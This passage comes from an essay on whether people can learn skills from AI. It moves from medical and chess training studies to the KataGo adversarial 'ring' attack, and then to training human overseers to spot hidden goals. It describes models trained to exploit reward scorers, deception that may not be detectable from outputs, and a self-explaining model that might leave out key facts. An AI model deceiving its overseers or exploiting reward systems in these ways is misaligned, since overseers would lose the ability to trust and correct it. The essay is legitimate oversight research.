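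The preference for reviewing wins appears to be a mistake, but the effects are small. Each reviewed loss was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each reviewed win with a fall of 0.05. Ten reviewed losses would correspond to a rise of half a point, while accuracy varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

Even the benefit of reviewing losses may come from players' motivation rather than the program. People who study their defeats are probably more motivated, and motivated players improve anyway. Riedl and Bogert tried to correct for motivation using two factors that affect whether a player gets a review: whether the player had used the feature before, and how many games other people reviewed that day, which drops when the servers fail. After this correction, feedback had no average effect on later play, whether it followed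 wins or losses.

The correction is questionable. It is supposed to remove the influence of motivation, but keen players probably discover the feature sooner, so having used it before is partly a sign of motivation. Riedl and Bogert control for time on the site and games played, but a trial that gave the feature to randomly chosen players would be more convincing.

Riedl and Bogert also conclude that access to AI widens the gap between strong and weak players. The improvement associated with feedback was 0.037 points for the stronger half and 0.021 for the weaker half, and the stronger players used feedback more. But these figures don't include the correction for motivation. If feedback has no effect of its own, keen and skilled players might have pulled ahead just as far without it, and Riedl and Bogert accept that this remains an open question. Similarly, only the colonoscopists who were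 already good improved in Okumura's study. Among Go professionals, however, the weakest improved at least as much as the strongest.

### Trainees who learned with AI and were tested without it

Studies of medical trainees test teaching better because researchers can randomly assign trainees to different lessons. In the most informative recent trial, Fu, Cui and colleagues (*Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, 2026) taught 52 ultrasound residents to grade thyroid lumps by cancer risk using TI-RADS, a standard system.

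The AI program in this trial judged each image separately and sometimes gave different answers for two views of the same lump. An instructor used these disagreements to start a discussion. Residents compared the views, looked for the cause of the disagreement, picked the most representative image and justified their own grade. The control group discussed the same 20 cases, also for 90 minutes, without the program's answers or these prompts. Both groups then graded new cases unaided.

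| Correct grades out of 20 | Before | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught with AI disagreements | 11.58 | 14.19 | 12.46 |
| Conventional teaching | 11.50 | 12.50 | 11.73 |

The AI group gained 2.6 cases and kept about a third of that gain after four weeks. By then, its lead over the control group was 0.73 of a case and no longer statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.08 to 1.55). Residents in the AI group still agreed with one another more than those in the control group did, so some of what they retained may have been a shared way of grading that wasn't always correct. Fu and colleagues credit the whole course rather than the AI disagreements alone, since only one group received the structured prompts.

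Without the four-week test, the course would have looked much more successful. Many trials don't include one. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (2026), 82 students had an hour of AI-assisted or conventional training in finding tooth decay on X-rays, then took the unaided test a day later.

Other studies are very small. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight radiology residents read chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into their software. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026), a review, describes a trial that divided 12 residents learning breast ultrasound into three groups. After training, those who learned with a diagnostic program scored 52 on average, against 54 with an expert teacher and 38 with self-study. The trial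 had about four people in each group, too few to establish that the program teaches as well as the expert.

In dermatology and pathology, no controlled trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have taught trainees with AI feedback and then tested them without it weeks later. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a 2026 review, still lists retention over time and dependence on the AI among the things researchers should measure.

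Visual skills can last longer than the thyroid result suggests. *Line-Field Confocal Optical Coherence Tomography* cites a one-day course, apparently taught without AI, in which general practitioners learned to examine skin lesions through a magnifying instrument. Their test scores rose right after the course and were still higher six months later, while a control group barely improved.

### What might make a skill last

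Three features of training seem likely to help: committing to an answer before seeing the machine's, getting feedback on each case, and practising on many varied cases. This is an inference from comparing studies, none of which isolated these features.

The evidence that attempting an answer first helps is indirect. Inexperienced Norwegian doctors saw the program's marks while they were searching, so they often couldn't know whether they would have found a polyp themselves, and they kept no measurable gain. The thyroid residents had to reach their own grades, and they kept some of their gains. But the chess players also made all their moves before they saw the corrections, and by Riedl and Bogert's corrected estimate, they learned nothing from those corrections. An attempt may help only if the learner then works out what went wrong.

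*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (2025), a review, contrasts two trials with medical students. AI-assisted training improved recognition of hip fractures, especially among students who started with low scores, but made no significant difference to the reading of chest X-rays. The hip-fracture group practised on 100 cases and the chest X-ray group on only 15. However, the chest program was also less accurate and had to detect several conditions at once, so the number of cases may not explain the difference.

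All of these trials taught skills that specialists already had. No published study appears to have followed experts for months after they learned a cue first discovered by a machine. The ophthalmologists who learned to judge sex from retinal photographs took their final test immediately after a 15-minute lesson.

Skill at using machine-found cues may fade faster than ordinary diagnostic skills, because experts get less practice with feedback at work. A doctor who removes a polyp can learn from the laboratory within days whether it was an adenoma. An ophthalmologist has no reason to keep guessing patients' sex, and a pathologist who notices tumour cells beside fat may wait years to learn whether the patient survived. Refresher sessions could replace the missing feedback. Fu and colleagues recommend testing them even for thyroid grading, which residents can practise at work.

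## Whether AI can train people to see what AI systems are doing

People could in principle learn about AI systems the way they have learned about retinas, tumours and board games. If a program found signs of hidden goals or coming mistakes in another AI system, the people overseeing that system might learn to notice those signs themselves. This would go further than training people to spot machine-made text and images, which only teaches them to tell where something came from.

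The argument for trying this has five premises:

1. AI systems give perceptible signs of the properties that overseers care about.
2. Researchers can isolate those signs and check them against known truth.
3. People can learn the signs well enough for their judgements to be useful.
4. The signs survive when developers retrain the system.
5. A trained person adds something that running the detector (the program that found the signs) does not.

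The clearest example of people learning such a sign comes from Go.

### A weakness in KataGo

KataGo, the program that Shin's group used to score professionals' moves, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for situations in which it plays badly. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. Go programs usually predict the opponent's replies with their own network, but the adversary used KataGo's, and it learned only from its own moves. Training therefore pushed it towards whatever beat KataGo, whether or not it was good Go.

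The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo was passing while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, so they trained another.

The second adversary exploits a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

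More search helped KataGo only a little. The table counts search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo already plays better than any human with 128 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

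Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, then learned the pattern from records of the adversary's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* reports that he was one level below the top amateur rank. He set up a small group for the program to surround, surrounded the resulting ring, and made its capture certain before the program began to defend it. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Mezha.Media, relaying a Financial Times interview, quotes him as saying the pattern was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

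Pelrine, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program then available on a public Go server. He also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones, although a professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when they were set to search 100,000 visits per move.

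Pelrine took no test before studying the adversary's games, but this matters less than it did in the medical studies, because even top professionals normally can't beat these programs. He was a single learner and helped write the paper, but other people have since used the pattern against KataGo, Leela Zero and three more programs, so his success probably didn't depend on unusual talent. The machine's contribution is also unusually clear, because enthusiasts and professionals had studied with KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

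### Signs, and a truth to check them against

In Go, the sign of the problem was a ring of stones that anyone could see on the board. KataGo's estimate of its chances gave almost no warning, so a person relying on it would have missed the problem. Someone who knew which positions KataGo misjudged would have noticed it from the stones.

Wang and colleagues also found a sign inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The network's activations were similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Burns and colleagues (2022) found internal signs in language models too, using contrasting pairs of inputs to find directions in a model's latent space that correlate with truth. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a short forum post, compares the chess work with this earlier research.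 An overseer can't perceive such a direction, though, unless someone builds a display for it.

The properties that overseers care about most may not show in a model's answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, accept that deceptive behaviour might be impossible to recognise from a model's inputs and outputs alone. If so, practice at reading its answers would not help people detect deception. The first premise is therefore well supported for some mistakes but uncertain for deliberate deception.

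The second premise was easy to satisfy in Go, because anyone with a theory about KataGo's weakness could test it by playing a game. No similar test shows whether a model has a hidden goal, but researchers can plant a goal themselves and ask other people to find it. Kim and colleagues cite an exercise of this kind by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three worked it out. The fourth could send the model prompts but could not examine its internals or training data.

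This is good evidence that people can find a planted flaw when they have enough access, but we can learn little from it about perception. The teams searched the training data, tried prompts that might reveal the flaw, and used software to examine the network. Nobody taught them to recognise a sign and then tested them on new models.

To train perception, researchers could plant flaws in half of a large set of models, let people practise on some of the models with feedback, and test them on the rest. The test would need to include models from other developers and flaws planted by other methods, because people might otherwise learn a spurious cue, such as a turn of phrase that comes from the planting procedure. Even then, accidental flaws could look quite different from planted ones.

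People may also misread a genuine sign by assuming it matches a familiar concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit tracks the human concept of sentiment, but what it tracks may differ systematically from that concept. An overseer who learned to read a "deception" signal could make the same mistake, with worse consequences.

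### How accurate overseers would have to be

People have learned to use some machine-found cues with a d′ of about 0.6 (in the retina) and others with a d′ of about 3 (the fatty sign in bowel cancer). Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 records of an AI system's work, ten of which contain a serious fault. The following figures assume a threshold halfway between the records with a serious fault and those without.

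| Overseer's d′ | Faulty records flagged | Sound records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 of 10 | 378 of 990 |
| 3 | 9 of 10 | 66 of 990 |

The first overseer has narrowed the records to 384 but missed four of the ten faults, which is hardly worth the effort. The second has narrowed them to 75 and missed one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more faults, so an improvement like the one in Vancouver would help little when faults are rare.

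The Go case looks much better than this, partly because Pelrine could steer the game towards a ring instead of having to pick out a few bad positions from thousands of ordinary ones. Overseers testing a model before its release can similarly construct situations in which a suspected fault should appear. Knowing about a weakness may be more useful for this testing than for reading through records, since a tester can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

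### What repairs did to the pattern

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 percent of the program's training games from positions in which an opponent was building a ring. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang's group then trained the adversary further against repaired versions, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

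Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. First, they trained KataGo for nine rounds, each against the latest adversary, and retrained the adversary after each round. Second, they trained a program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might cause the trouble with large rings.

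| Program | Repair | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | training on ring positions | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | the same, plus positions from newer attacks | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Tseng's version of KataGo | nine rounds against new adversaries | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Tseng's new program | vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

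(The 27 percent comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of the work.)

All of these adversaries used rings. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training on examples protected KataGo from the old attacks but not from newly trained ones. The new attacks were harder to find than the first, and the most recent network in these tests dates from May 2024, so current versions may be safer.

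In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer attributes the persistence of the weakness to how varied and rare the rings are. They differ in size, enclosed space, the number of empty points around each group and many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. They rarely appear when the program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well. People handle the variations much more easily. Tseng and colleagues say the differences look subtle to a human, who can defend against one ring about as easily as another.

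Attacking was less straightforward. Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and tried to copy them, again without a computer's help during play.

| Attack | Program | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with a more intricate shape | KataGo, December 2023, 512 visits | won after more than 20 attempts |
| Larger ring | KataGo, December 2023, 4,096 visits | won on the third attempt |
| Ring | vision transformer, 65,536 visits | won, and found it the easiest of the four |
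| Gift of two stones | KataGo, December 2023 | won at 1 visit, failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 |

The general idea of the ring therefore still held after at least 17 months of repairs and a change of network, but the details changed. A person who had learned only the first version would have needed new lessons, and a lot of practice for one version. This is fairly encouraging for the fourth premise, because people seem to transfer a general idea between versions better than the networks do.

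The KataGo case is favourable, though, because the developer was trying to remove the weakness itself. If he had succeeded, the sign would no longer have mattered. A retina does not change when doctors learn to read it, but training a model on human approval may remove the signs that people rely on and leave the underlying fault.

Developers also replace their models quickly. Leading models stay at the top for a median of about seven weeks (Epoch AI, 2026). Even the short Vancouver lesson took four phases of work to prepare. Finding a new sign can also be slow. Wang's group used the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 2,223 days to train the adversary that found the ring, and another 1,155 days to get past the first repair. Many processors can share that work, but each new search still costs money.

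Overseers would at least need a way to tell when their training is out of date. They could take a short unaided test on each new model, using cases in which researchers already know the answer. A fall in accuracy would show that the signs they learned no longer work. A good score would be weaker evidence that the signs still work, since the test can only include faults that people have already found or planted.

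### Three proposals for learning from models

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes an approach called microscope AI, which avoids the problem of changing signs. Developers train a model, but instead of letting it act, people study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. They then use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves. Because the model is only studied, it doesn't change, so lessons drawn from it should stay accurate.

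Hubinger also considers whether each proposal could satisfy the uses people have for advanced AI, which he calls performance competitiveness. Microscope AI looks weak here because a business that wants software written by tomorrow will not wait for its staff to learn from a model's internals. In the nearest thing to a trial with experts, four grandmasters studied ideas that Schut and colleagues had extracted from AlphaZero, and they still missed more than half of the puzzles afterwards.

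Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for machines' concepts. They argue that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would differ on close inspection. Long descriptions in existing words might cover a machine's concept, but they would be clumsy and hard to combine with other ideas. A good new word should be general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to tell the listener something.

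They make such a word by adding an entry to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it. Two of their words convey human ideas to the model, the length of a response and the variety among responses. A third represents the model's own notion of a good response. People can use this third word in an ordinary prompt and study the responses.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can use a word to refer to a concept without understanding it. This seems to be the main limit of the proposal. Naming AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre would make it easier to discuss, but a player would still have to learn from examples what the name covers. New words could help organise a lesson and might discourage people from assuming they already know what a machine's concept means.

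Kim and colleagues go furthest in proposing that the model itself do the teaching. In their approach, agentic interpretability, a language model holds a long conversation with a person, tracks what that person knows and misunderstands, and chooses its explanations accordingly. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and then design puzzles to suit that player. The player could also ask questions, which the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could not do.

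The example is hypothetical, and the proposal would be hard to evaluate. Each person's replies shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one, and researchers can't easily repeat a conversation to see which part worked. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing some human learners with language models, but they still want to measure whether real people get better at a task, such as finding errors in a model. An unaided test on new cases would measure this well.

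### When the teacher is the same kind of system

A model that teaches people about itself could leave out what they most need to know. Kim and colleagues accept this, and say that their approach may be unsuitable for a model that successfully deceives people and that inspecting its internals directly may be better suited to high-stakes work. Even a cooperative model might adjust its behaviour in undesirable ways to the person it is talking to.

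They offer several replies, one of which is about timing. In mid-2025, they judged that the most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to use this period to catch up. That reply gets weaker with every new generation of models, and people might not notice when the period has ended.

Another reply is that researchers could check the model's account while it is teaching. They would change parts of the network during the conversation, for example by switching off some connections, and ask the model to explain the effects. If its explanation didn't match what they had done, they would have reason to distrust it. Kim and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. They also think that long questioning alone would make a false story hard to maintain. The first check is more convincing because it uses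 evidence that the model does not control. Long questioning works only if the model slips and the person notices, and a more capable model should slip less often.

Someone could also use a different AI system as the teacher, but it may share the first system's weakness. The ring attack works against KataGo, Leela Zero and several other Go programs, all of which probably learned in broadly similar ways. A player who had asked Leela Zero whether KataGo's ring was safe might well have got the wrong answer.

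The adversary was also the same kind of system as KataGo, with a similar network, search and training procedure. But Pelrine didn't have to trust it, because it gave him only records of games KataGo had lost, without explanations, and he could test what he learned from them by playing. The teacher's independence seems to matter less than whether learners can check the lesson against something the teacher doesn't control. Learners don't have such a check when the lesson is about a hidden goal.

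### Why teach people if a detector exists

The obvious objection to training people to detect the sign is that someone could just run the program that already detects it. The program doesn't get tired, and it can examine every record instead of a sample.

A second opinion from a weakly trained person would add very little. Suppose the detector has a d′ of 2, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.921, and the person has a d′ of 0.6. If their errors are independent, the best way of combining their judgements gives

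√(2² + 0.6²) ≈ 2.09

or an AUC of 0.930. Even this small gain is too generous, because a person who learned the cue from the detector will tend to make the same errors. If the person could match the detector's d′ of 2 using different evidence, the combined AUC would be 0.977. The value of a trained person therefore depends mostly on noticing things that the detector misses.

Go players who had understood the ring beat both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Without further training, the adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. This comparison somewhat understates the adversary's ability, because it was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and more training would probably have raised its win rate. But that training takes a great deal of computing, while Pelrine needed only the idea and some practice.

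People also helped with the repairs. According to Tseng and colleagues, the first positions KataGo's developer added to its training were written by hand, based on the adversary's strategy. Online players then discovered other arrangements of the ring, and some of these went into the training too. A detector that only raised an alarm would not have given people the understanding they needed to look for variations.

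There are also more ordinary reasons to train people. A detector may be unavailable, or the overseer may need to judge whether its alarm is correct. People who rely on a detector might also lose the habit of looking for themselves, though the colonoscopy studies provide only weak evidence of that.

Other AI systems could eventually take over this work as well. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) notes that researchers have spent decades designing interpretable models for people to read, and develops some for language models to read instead. AI agents got better results when they used models that scored higher on its readability tests. The readers in those tests were language models, so the tests don't show whether people would also find these models easier to understand. An overseer who received only an AI reader's conclusions would again depend on a system that might share the weaknesses of the one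 it was examining.
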